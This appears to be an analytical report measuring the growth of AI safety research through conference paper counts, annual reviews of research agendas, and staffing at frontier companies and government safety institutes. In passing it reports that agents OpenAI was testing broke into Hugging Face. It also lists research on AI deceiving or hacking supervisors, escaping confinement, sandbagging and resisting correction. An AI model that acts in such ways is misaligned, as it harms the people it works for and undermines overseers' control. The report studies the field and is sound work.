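Using one definition for every year doesn't completely solve the problem of relabelling, because the classifier uses only titles and abstracts, and researchers choose how to describe their work there. Suppose an experiment tests how misleading prompts affect language models. Its abstract might have been about robustness in 2021, but about jailbreaks and safe deployment in 2025. The classifier could reasonably count only the 2025 paper, so safety research would appear to grow even though the work had stayed the same.

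The word "alignment" also makes the papers harder to count. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the subject, notes that researchers don't agree on a definition, and that the word can also refer to matching up two languages in machine translation. A language model that reads the whole abstract should recognize the translation papers, but a keyword search might not. It is less clear whether a classifier should count the many papers on training chatbots to follow instructions and match people's preferences, because companies now routinely do this, through RLHF for example, to make a better product.

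The conference study includes 457 papers on alignment training over all eight years. Even if every one of them had appeared in 2025 and none was really about safety, there would still be 287 safety papers in 2025, six times the 2022 total, and safety's share would still have grown 2.4-fold.

The same can be done for fashionable vocabulary in general. If half of the 744 papers in 2025 were ordinary work with a safety label, and all 48 in 2022 were genuine safety work, safety's share would still have tripled. Relabelling would have to account for about 84% of the 2025 papers to cancel the rise. That seems very unlikely, but it seems quite possible that the real rise was three- or fourfold rather than 6.3-fold. Someone could narrow this down by having people classify a few hundred papers from both years from the full text, with the dates hidden.

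If the classifier misses the same fraction of safety papers every year, the measured growth rate doesn't change. If it wrongly includes a constant fraction of other papers, the measured growth rate is too low. For example, wrongly including 0.5% of non-safety papers would account for about 25 of the 48 papers in 2022, but only 58 of the 744 in 2025. The number of remaining papers would have grown about 30-fold. Errors exaggerate growth only if they become more common over time, which fashionable vocabulary might cause.

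False positives are a bigger worry for ETO because its classifier searches a large literature. Wrongly including 1% of 1.2 million AI articles would add about 12,000 articles to a total of 30,000. ETO built its training data with labelling rules and kept only those with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule marked as safety research were safety research. This figure describes individual rules and doesn't give the error rate of the finished count, but it suggests that the total can't be stated much more exactly than "tens of thousands".

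### Work that never reaches a conference

In 2022 most alignment research was not in conference papers. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) collected 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, about three posts for every paper. Output had grown from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400, compared with the 48 conference papers that the later study found for 2022. The two numbers are not equivalent, because a forum post can be much shorter than a paper and needs no peer review, but someone who read only conference papers in 2022 would have missed most of the discussion.

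They would also have got the wrong idea of what it was about. Kirchner and colleagues converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and had an algorithm group similar items. They named the five resulting groups after skimming what was in them:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, on basic concepts and theory
- tool alignment, on systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
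- AI governance
- value alignment, on learning what people want

The foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work, but it had little connection with the applied groups, and relatively few people wrote most of it. The group's work also appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum, which is probably one reason agent foundations has only 27 papers in the conference study.

The project also shows how a count can go wrong. At first, the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to fall after 2020, although forum posts were increasing. A team member explained in the comments on *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, a shorter account of the project, that the team had taken most of the papers from reading lists that nobody had updated since 2020.

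To correct this, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cited, and ran it on arXiv's main AI category. When they included everything that scored above 75%, the decline became a rapid increase. The false decline came from their strict initial selection, which was meant to keep out irrelevant papers.

A more recent project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, found papers through their citations. It started with about 350 safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude pick out the ones about safety. Its database has close to 4,000 papers, compared with about 2,300 published since 2020 in the conference study. It therefore includes a lot of work that these conferences didn't publish, but it leans towards papers that resemble the first 350 and misses most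 blog posts.

The man who built the database thought most of the papers had little substance and that academics had written them mainly to advance their careers. He was new to the field and offered this as an impression, so it is weak evidence about quality. But the counts are not evidence against his view, because they weight trivial and important papers equally.

Companies may also never write up some of their safety work, so outsiders can't count it. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, a report on ETO's figures from April 2024, noted that technology companies would say safety is built into their work, which may be true.

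Nobody appears to have repeated Kirchner and colleagues' count of forum posts for 2025 or 2026, and the conference study lists preprints and forum posts only as possible future work. Researchers may therefore have simply moved from the forum to conferences. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of the researchers in a 2022 survey considered the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing research. If they now submit the same work to NeurIPS, the conference count rises without any additional research.

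Some of the growth probably comes from work that would once have been posted on the forum, but this can't explain most of it. Former forum posters would often have a link to one of the tracked organisations or funders, and only 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 had such a link. Even if all 150 would once have been forum posts, that leaves about 800 safety papers from two conferences in 2026, compared with 48 from three in 2022.

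## Comparing the annual reviews of research agendas

The annual reviews of technical AI safety give better evidence than paper counts on whether researchers stay with a line of work long enough to build on it. They list research agendas by name, so one can look up the same agenda in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Of 48 lines of work in the first edition, about 26 are still recognisable in the third. Some of the rest were only relabelled, because the compilers reorganised the list heavily in 2025. The last two editions came out in December, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October.

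### How the compilers made the reviews

Gavin wrote the 2023 edition without funding, using public documents and, where he could, private correspondence. For each agenda he tried to record a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (how the work is supposed to make AI safer), some of the people involved, the number of full-time equivalents, the year's outputs, published critiques, funders and a rough budget. Many of these fields contain only a question mark. He thought the list probably still included more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to complain.

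The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), had five authors, including Stephen McAleese, who made the headcounts. They started from the 2023 list, moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate section, and put those they knew to be inactive in a "graveyard". To find new agendas, they searched conference papers and preprints, collected every Alignment Forum post, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. They included whatever seemed relevant to them. They also added judgments about which of 13 standard alignment problems each agenda might help with, what kind of work it involved, and whether it was aimed at a world where alignment is easy or hard.

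Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to the *Methodology* page on the review's website, the team collected about 3,300 candidate links. A language model removed irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. Because the model had systematic blind spots, the team reviewed and reclassified the remaining links by hand. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves. If an agenda seemed to have no outputs, they usually asked the people working on it whether the team had missed something.

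| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Not given | About one hour | About two hours |
| Main sources | What Gavin had heard of | Previous list, Alignment Forum, conferences, preprints | Preprint searches, papers of about 120 researchers, forums, newsletters, conferences |
| Outside comments | 26 people thanked | 14 people thanked | 10 people asked to review the draft, then 50 specialists asked for a quick check |
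| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |

The compilers call the reviews shallow and admit that they are specialists in almost none of the work. In two hours, a reviewer can find an agenda's main papers but hardly has time to read them.

### Why the number of links is not a growth rate

The number of links quadrupled in two years. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives two reasons, "We looked harder and the field has grown", but there is no good way to tell how much each contributed.

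The team estimates that the field grew around 20% a year. At that rate, 200 links in 2023 would have become about 290 in 2025, and the more thorough search would explain the other 510. But the number of safety papers at the three large machine-learning conferences grew more than sevenfold in the same two years, from 101 to 744. If everything the reviews cover had grown that fast, a search no better than the one in 2023 would have found nearly 1,500 links. So the fourfold rise could reflect either slow growth and a much better search, or fast growth and a search that found a smaller share of the work each year.

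### Which agendas survived

Tracking agendas across editions requires a rule for what counts as the same agenda. The figures here start from every 2023 entry with its own summary, except those in the section on organisations that pursue many things at once. Activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity as it runs, appears twice in 2023 but counts once. This gives 48 agendas.

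An agenda counts as surviving if a later edition has an active entry with the same aim, as judged by its name, summary and theory of change. The researchers can change, because in a settled discipline new people take over old questions. A passing mention or a paper listed under another heading is not enough.

By this rule, 38 of the 48 agendas survived into 2024, including two that merged with each other. The results for 2025 are less clear.

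| What had happened by 2025 | Agendas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Own entry, much the same name | 9 | Control, mild optimisation, natural abstractions |
| Own entry, new name | 10 | Externalised reasoning oversight, now chain-of-thought monitoring |
| Split into several entries | 2 | Capability evaluations, prosaic alignment |
| Merged into a broader entry | 5 | Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, now guaranteed-safe AI |
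| Unclear | 5 | OpenAI's Superalignment |
| No active entry | 17 | Imitation learning, performative prediction, shard theory |

Someone else applying the rule would probably disagree about a few of these. Some individual histories show what the categories hide.

**Mild optimisation** has the same description in all three editions. The aim is for an AI system to settle for a good enough result, because a system that maximises will exploit any flaw in the goal people gave it. In 2023 Gavin guessed that two people worked on this and named nobody. The 2024 edition lists three researchers. The 2025 edition estimates 10 to 50 FTEs and lists four outputs, a Google DeepMind paper and three pieces by Roland Pihlakas, one of them co-written. There is little sign of a group continuing the work from year to year.

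Weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, entered the list in 2024 with eight names and an estimate of 10 to 50 FTEs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) has the same summary, but only three names and an estimate of 2 to 20 FTEs. Nora Belrose is the only person on both lists. The lists are samples, so the turnover may be smaller than this suggests.

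Externalised reasoning oversight was a 2023 Anthropic agenda to have models print their actual reasoning in English and to penalise reasoning that looked dangerous. In 2024 it was among the agendas without public outputs. By 2025, companies were selling models that reason at length before answering, and chain-of-thought monitoring had 17 outputs and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety scaffolds, which surround a model with classifiers and monitors, also had no entry in 2024 and reappeared in 2025 as safeguards.

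Social-instinct AGI is Steve Byrnes's attempt to work out which brain circuits produce human social instincts, in the hope of adapting some of them for AI. The first version of the 2024 review left it out. The compilers restored the entry after Byrnes mentioned the omission in the comments and linked to a summary of his year's work. He is well known in the field and reads these reviews, and a less visible researcher might have stayed off the list. In 2025 the entry became brainlike-AGI safety.

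OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to prepare for an automated alignment researcher. In 2024 the compilers listed the team's name in the graveyard but kept its agenda on the active list. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team and its leaders had left, and the reply was that others were continuing the work. In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI, though a broad entry covers using existing models to align later ones.

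Shard theory models an AI system's behaviour as the product of many separate influences, called shards. The 2024 edition lists shard theory's "descendents" and describes the work as more of an empirical machine-learning agenda. The outputs included gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network. The 2025 edition has no entry for shard theory but lists gradient routing under unlearning, research on removing knowledge or abilities from models.

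Many of the 17 missing agendas may have dispersed in the same way. At least six named an organisation or a person in their 2023 title, including EleutherAI's interpretability work and Conjecture's plan to imitate human reasoning. In 2025 the team organised agendas more by type of solution and less by leader, so such entries would disappear even if everyone had kept working. Belrose, listed first for EleutherAI in the 2024 edition, is an author of several papers in the 2025 section on interpretability.

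Nearly half of the small agendas survived. Ten of the 17 missing agendas had an estimated five full-time equivalents or fewer in 2023, as did nine of the 26 survivors. Several of those nine, such as natural abstractions (whether different minds tend to form the same concepts) and the learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and of what it would mean to align them), each depended heavily on one committed researcher.

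### How this compares with the turnover before 2023

Gavin said that the active agendas had changed completely in five years, except for headings so vague that almost anything would fit them. He wondered whether the same would be true in 2028 and suspected that a couple of agendas would still be around.

Two of those five years have passed. If agendas keep disappearing at the same rate, the number left in 2028 will be

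48 × (26/48)^(5/2) ≈ 10

or about 16 if the five unclear cases count as survivors. Either would be much more continuity than Gavin described for the previous five years.

The comparison somewhat overstates continuity in the recent period. Gavin relied on memory, whereas the newer figure comes from matching lists, and the broader 2025 categories are easier to match. For example, ambitious mechanistic interpretability aimed in 2023 to completely reconstruct a model's algorithms. Its successor, reverse engineering, has 33 outputs, many of them about a single mechanism in a small model. Under a stricter rule, these would count as different agendas. But if even just the nine agendas that kept much the same name last until 2028, there will not have been another complete turnover.

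The strategy behind the agendas has changed less than their names. In 2023 Gavin described the field's real plan as throwing together a dozen techniques that work on current systems and hoping for the best. In his editorial for the 2025 edition, he wrote that the world's de facto strategy was still to adjust models' outputs with a stack of techniques that everyone admits are individually weak. Companies don't publish the full stack, so outside researchers mostly test one method at a time, in conditions unlike those it would be used in. That makes it hard for results to accumulate, even within an agenda that lasts for years.

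The same editorial singles out emergent misalignment as a discovery that did start a new line of work quickly. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. The 2025 edition lists 17 outputs on this effect, which has no entry in either earlier edition. Researchers working on it were at least reacting to the same result, which is one of the things a paradigm is supposed to make possible.

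### Changes of classification

The 2023 and 2024 reviews divided research mainly into understanding models and controlling them. The 2025 review divided it mainly into black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which examines its internals. Evaluation, previously part of understanding, became a top-level section because it had grown so large. A new section covers research that starts from many interacting AI systems instead of one. Theory and "make AI solve it", which means using AI to do or supervise alignment work, were top-level sections in all three editions.

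Many entries moved between categories without changing, so the constant reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean that the field has no agreed structure. The learning-theoretic agenda was among the "galaxy-brained end-to-end solutions" in 2023, directly under theory in 2024, and under ontology identification (working out how AI systems represent the world) in 2025. Its stated aim stayed almost the same throughout. Moves like this reveal very little about the research, because they came from the compilers' attempts to make a long list usable.

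By contrast, evaluation gained its own section and more entries because there was much more work to sort, though the compilers chose how to divide it. The 2024 edition had one entry for capability and safety evaluations and one for red-teaming. The 2025 edition has 12 in the new section, including separate ones for deception, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and self-replication.

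The compilers' difficulties are better evidence of an unsettled field than the changes themselves. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* notes that a lot of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous", and suggests that its categories may be wrong or that a tree may be the wrong structure. In 2025 the team tried automatic clustering and asked a language model to revise the categories to fit the papers, but neither worked well. The new categories don't separate the work cleanly either. Unlearning and steering are both under black-box safety, although unlearning is partly white-box and the entry on steering describes it as manipulating a model's internal representations. Papers on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth, appear both in their own entry and in a black-box one.

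This happens in mature fields too. A biochemistry paper belongs to both biology and chemistry, and nobody concludes that either field is pre-paradigmatic. A fairer test would be to have two teams independently sort the same year's papers. If their categories were similar, we could learn something about the field from changes between years. Without such a test, I'd attribute most of the reclassification to the editors.

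### Outputs by area in 2025

Adding up the outputs that Arb Research lists under each agenda gives the following totals.

| Area | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluation | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3% |
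| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% |

Another 54 outputs are listed under individual companies, for a total of 826 listings. The number of separate works is smaller because some are listed more than once. For example, an OpenAI paper on how "persona" features inside a model control emergent misalignment is listed under OpenAI, character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training). At least three works appear twice within interpretability alone. Duplicates may also be why the team gives the number of links as about 700 in one place and about 800 in another.

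A few agendas account for much of the total. Red-teaming has 57 outputs, and sparse coding, an attempt to break a model's internal activity into understandable features, has 44. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, but only six on weapons of mass destruction.

Interpretability's share is close to the 28% it had in the study of conference papers, although the two projects used different sources and categories. Theory as a whole makes up 8% of the listings, while agent foundations made up only about 1% of the safety papers at conferences. The difference may be partly because theory is a broader category and partly because the review also includes forum posts.

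The output totals are a poor guide to where people work. The team estimates that more than 500 FTEs do iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models' outputs that Gavin called prosaic alignment in 2023. That is nearly as many people as McAleese counted in all technical work, though his count leaves out most people doing iterative alignment. The two entries for adjusting models during and after their initial training have only 18 outputs between them. Companies have little reason to publish routine work, and when they do, a long report on a model's safety counts as one output, the same as a blog post.

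### Which problems the agendas address

The compilers also guessed which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list of 13 that David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, published in August 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each problem. The problems are "orthodox" only to people who expect AI systems far more capable than humans and worry about losing control of them.

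| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| Capable agents have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
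| Measures to prevent catastrophe should be fair and sane | 4 |
| People cannot bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Measures to prevent catastrophe need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Such measures need plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |

The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 assignments, and the maze experiment illustrated the first of them. This looks like some agreement about what matters. The low counts don't all mean neglect, since some problems were largely outside the review's scope. According to the 2024 edition, these included measures to prevent catastrophe and the risk of someone else deploying an unsafe system first. Resistance to correction is within scope, so its count of six agendas is stronger evidence of neglect.

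The compilers also changed which problems they thought some agendas would help with. They moved mild optimisation from goals that generalise wrongly in 2024 to the difficulty of specifying values in 2025, although its description hadn't changed. They moved causal abstractions, which tries to match a network's internal workings to a simpler algorithm, from the difficulty of specifying values and the risk of AI fooling its supervisors to goals that generalise wrongly. The table also counts agendas, so splitting one in two doubles its weight without adding any research.

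### Missing critiques and invented titles

The reviews favour work that is clear enough to publish, and they also leave out exploratory research. The 2024 review attributes this omission to the practice of listing agendas, since people who are still working out what to do rarely have a manifesto. New agendas will therefore seem to appear more suddenly than they do, and early attempts that were abandoned may go unrecorded.

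The lack of critiques is a bigger gap for anyone interested in how the field settles disputes. The compilers found none for 16 of the 46 lines of work in the 2024 edition. The 2025 team searched citations and forum links and concluded that technical critiques are somewhat rare, but also that its own coverage was probably severely lacking. The second point is fair, since the 2023 edition cites a critique of behaviour alignment theory, which predicts the properties of advanced AI with formal models, but the 2024 entry says that none was found. A reader also pointed out that a piece by Nate Soares of MIRI, listed as a critique of guaranteed-safe AI, was really a summary of the plan. The same reader had already made this correction to the 2023 edition.

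The most embarrassing errors were in the 2025 entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment. A reader who worked on the research noticed that the three listed outputs had correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The reader suspected a language model had made up the titles and the critique. The team said people had written the whole review and that it had used language models only for limited tasks, such as extracting details about papers. The corrected entry lists the three real titles and no critiques.

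Other entries had the same problem. The review's list of work on synthetic data credits Said Boulite and colleagues with a paper on inoculation prompting, a method that asks a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. Elsewhere, the review credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. A paper on unsupervised elicitation also has different authors in two places. These mistakes matter a great deal to someone using the database to find out who works on what, but less for the totals by area, as long as each link leads to a real paper that belongs there.

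## Following safety work into companies and government institutes

Where safety research takes place can be measured by who employs the researchers, who writes the papers, or who controls the models and data the research needs. Frontier companies employ between 15% and about half of technical safety staff, depending on what counts as safety work. Leading universities publish more safety papers than leading companies, but the companies' papers attract more citations, and the companies decide who may study their models. The clearest change has been in government. McAleese's lists contain no safety institute founded before 2023, and by 2025 the British, American and European institutes had about 135 people between them.

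### Safety teams at four companies

OpenAI's safety teams have been the least stable. In 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of Olson's column on safety staff.

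In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on it before moving to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused both of leaking information, though it was not clear what information. That August the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the group working on the safety of AGI. Those who had left included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

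Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who was on its safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research work from its offices for six days to study how its models behaved. Korbak was their technical contact, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

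Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a 9 October statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter. OpenAI didn't say what else they had done, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

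The same month, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models, also left. He complained that the company was not careful enough as it moved quickly from one launch to the next, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused company. Anthropic has since lost safety staff of its own. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the leading companies were racing towards ever more powerful models. He had previously worked at OpenAI, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

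Google DeepMind seems to have had no comparable public split. Thomas and Eli estimated its alignment team at 20 to 25 full-time equivalents in 2022, and a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its safety team had more than 40 people by 2025. McAleese lists an alignment and safety team of about five people at Meta, founded in 2025 for the company's superintelligence work.

These stories are weak evidence that the teams shrank. Journalists report resignations that come with a public warning but usually not the hiring of another safety researcher, and the companies publish no staff figures that would show the net change.

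### How many safety staff the companies have

Outsiders have made three counts, and they disagree by far more than the teams can plausibly have changed.

| Company | Thomas and Eli, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 | Olson, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50–55 | 45 | about 250 |
| Anthropic | – | 40 | 119 |
| Meta | – | 5 | – |
| xAI | – | – | 2 or 3 |

Most of the jump in the first row must come from a difference in how people were counted. The row would otherwise mean that the two oldest teams shrank slightly in three years and then grew more than fivefold in about a year.

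When the companies declined to give her staff figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. It crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, which included aligning models with human values, keeping AI tools secure and making sure that they don't send users into psychosis. Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly, considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

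Olson's column therefore does describe what she counted, despite Mentat's complaint, and her definition is clearly broader than McAleese's. Putting her number into his total mixes researchers with people who do security or protect users' mental health. But web searches also miss people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but refused to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. If so, counting only the members of safety teams will miss some of these people.

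The 2025 agenda review went further and included the post-training teams at most AI companies, which account for its estimate of more than 500 FTEs in iterative alignment. The companies' share of the field depends almost entirely on how broadly safety work is defined. In McAleese's figures, the four companies have 90 of 604 technical FTEs, or 15%. Replacing his figure with Olson's for the companies she covers raises the share to about 42%. Adding 500 people in iterative alignment to McAleese's original list raises it to about 53%. The two higher shares are probably exaggerated, because they broaden the definition for companies but not for everyone else. A university researcher who works on security or chatbots' effects on mental health would also qualify under Olson's definition.

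None of this establishes that the companies' share of researchers grew after 2022. OpenAI and DeepMind alone had 50 to 55 of McAleese's 300 technical FTEs that year, or about 17%, and Anthropic's researchers would have raised the share. On the narrow definition, the companies' share was at least as high in 2022 as in 2025. McAleese probably undercounted the companies in 2025, so their true share may have risen, but no two comparable counts show that it did.

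The 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted were about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees, a proportion Olson likened to a rounding error. But the total includes many people who do no research, and their number has grown quickly. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed job advertisements and found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open posts and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety's share of all employees could therefore fall even if safety grew as fast as the rest of research.

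Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Olson reports that one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. She cites this as evidence that the company puts little money behind its principles. It also shows that one safety employee in the right post can affect a product that millions of people use.

### Government institutes

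The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, then renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mandate in February 2025. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It says its job is to study what advanced AI can do, develop and test ways to reduce the risks, and work with companies and other governments.

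In his 2025 lists, McAleese counts 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the institute, which gives it more technical safety researchers than any single company. Mint's September 2026 column *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million presumably covers several years.

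In October 2026, the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is almost two years of the institute's spending at the current rate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Budget also set aside £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

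The institute also pays for research outside government. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including Canada's safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund is small compared with the institute's own budget, but £15 million would pay for a lot of researchers in a field this small. A count of the institute's staff leaves these researchers out, because they work at universities and non-profits.

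The American institute has had a much harder time. It also dates from 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. McAleese counts ten staff there, all on his non-technical list. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

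In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who left within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

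By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Yadav explained in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump had signed an order in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. More importantly, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the director of science policy and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs.

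Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre had stopped publishing before the October plan became public, so the move can't fully explain why it stopped. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the same two White House officials to help manage the centre six months earlier, so their influence may predate the plan.

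Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU's AI Office has legal powers over companies, because its job includes enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It opened in 2024, and McAleese lists it with 50 governance staff and no technical staff. A regulator's staff may spend little time on research, so counting them as part of a research field is generous. McAleese's non-technical list also includes two small Chinese bodies, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which have 15 people between them.

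In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, with nine countries and the EU as its first members. It too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Far fewer institutes have "safety" in their names in late 2026 than in 2024, although the British and American bodies both still exist to evaluate advanced models.

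The three main institutes have 135 people, about 12% of the 1,093 technical and non-technical FTEs on McAleese's lists. He lists none of these institutes before 2023, so the rise from zero is much larger than any plausible error in his estimates. Whether it lasts depends on the country. Funding in Britain has grown under governments of both main parties, while the American centre has lost directors, public output and some of its independence.

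### New posts and changes of employer

Companies and institutes can grow without researchers leaving other employers to join them. The table below sorts the organisations on McAleese's technical list by type of employer, using his 2025 staff figures for both years.

| Employer | Organisations that existed in 2022 | Organisations active in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 85 FTEs (22%) | 90 FTEs (15%) |
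| Universities | 143 (37%) | 131 (22%) |
| Governments | 0 | 51 (8%) |
| Non-profits, start-ups, training programmes and individuals | 158 (41%) | 332 (55%) |
| Total | 386 | 604 |

The companies' falling share therefore means little, but the table shows more reliably where new organisations appeared. Of the 243 FTEs at organisations founded since 2023, 184 are at non-profits, start-ups and similar groups, 51 are in governments, and eight are in Meta's team and one university group.

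METR, with 31 FTEs, counts as a new organisation founded in 2023, but it grew out of evaluation work that Beth Barnes had begun at ARC, so only some of its posts were new.

Several of the best-known people who changed employer moved between companies. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Leike joined Anthropic after Superalignment collapsed. Kirchner, who had led the 2022 count of alignment papers, worked at OpenAI and later helped write Anthropic's study of automated researchers. Coxon also went from OpenAI to Anthropic. These moves changed which company had the stronger safety team but didn't bring anyone into the companies from outside. Izmailov left safety research to work on reasoning while still at OpenAI, a change that a study of employers alone would have missed.

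The counts also suggest that most company safety staff were newcomers. Olson's 373 people outnumber McAleese's entire technical field of 2022, so they could not all have come from it, and McAleese counted 514 technical FTEs outside the companies in 2025. Anyone among the 373 who was not in the 2022 field must have entered later, or must do security and similar work that McAleese's count left out.

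The companies were hiring fast enough to need people from outside. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that within one year, apparently 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Together they added 610 people, twice the number working in the technical safety field the year before, though most of the recruits did other work.

Most of the change came from new posts rather than from existing researchers moving. Companies and governments created these posts mostly for people who had not been in the field in 2022, and non-profits and start-ups did the same on a larger scale than is often assumed. These figures show no sign that universities emptied. However, they do not track individual academics, so a professor who leaves for a company might disappear from one row without appearing in another.

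### Who writes the papers and who gets cited

People outside the companies write most of the safety papers at the big conferences, but companies have a much bigger role when measured by citations. In a Social Science Research Council (SSRC) working paper, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

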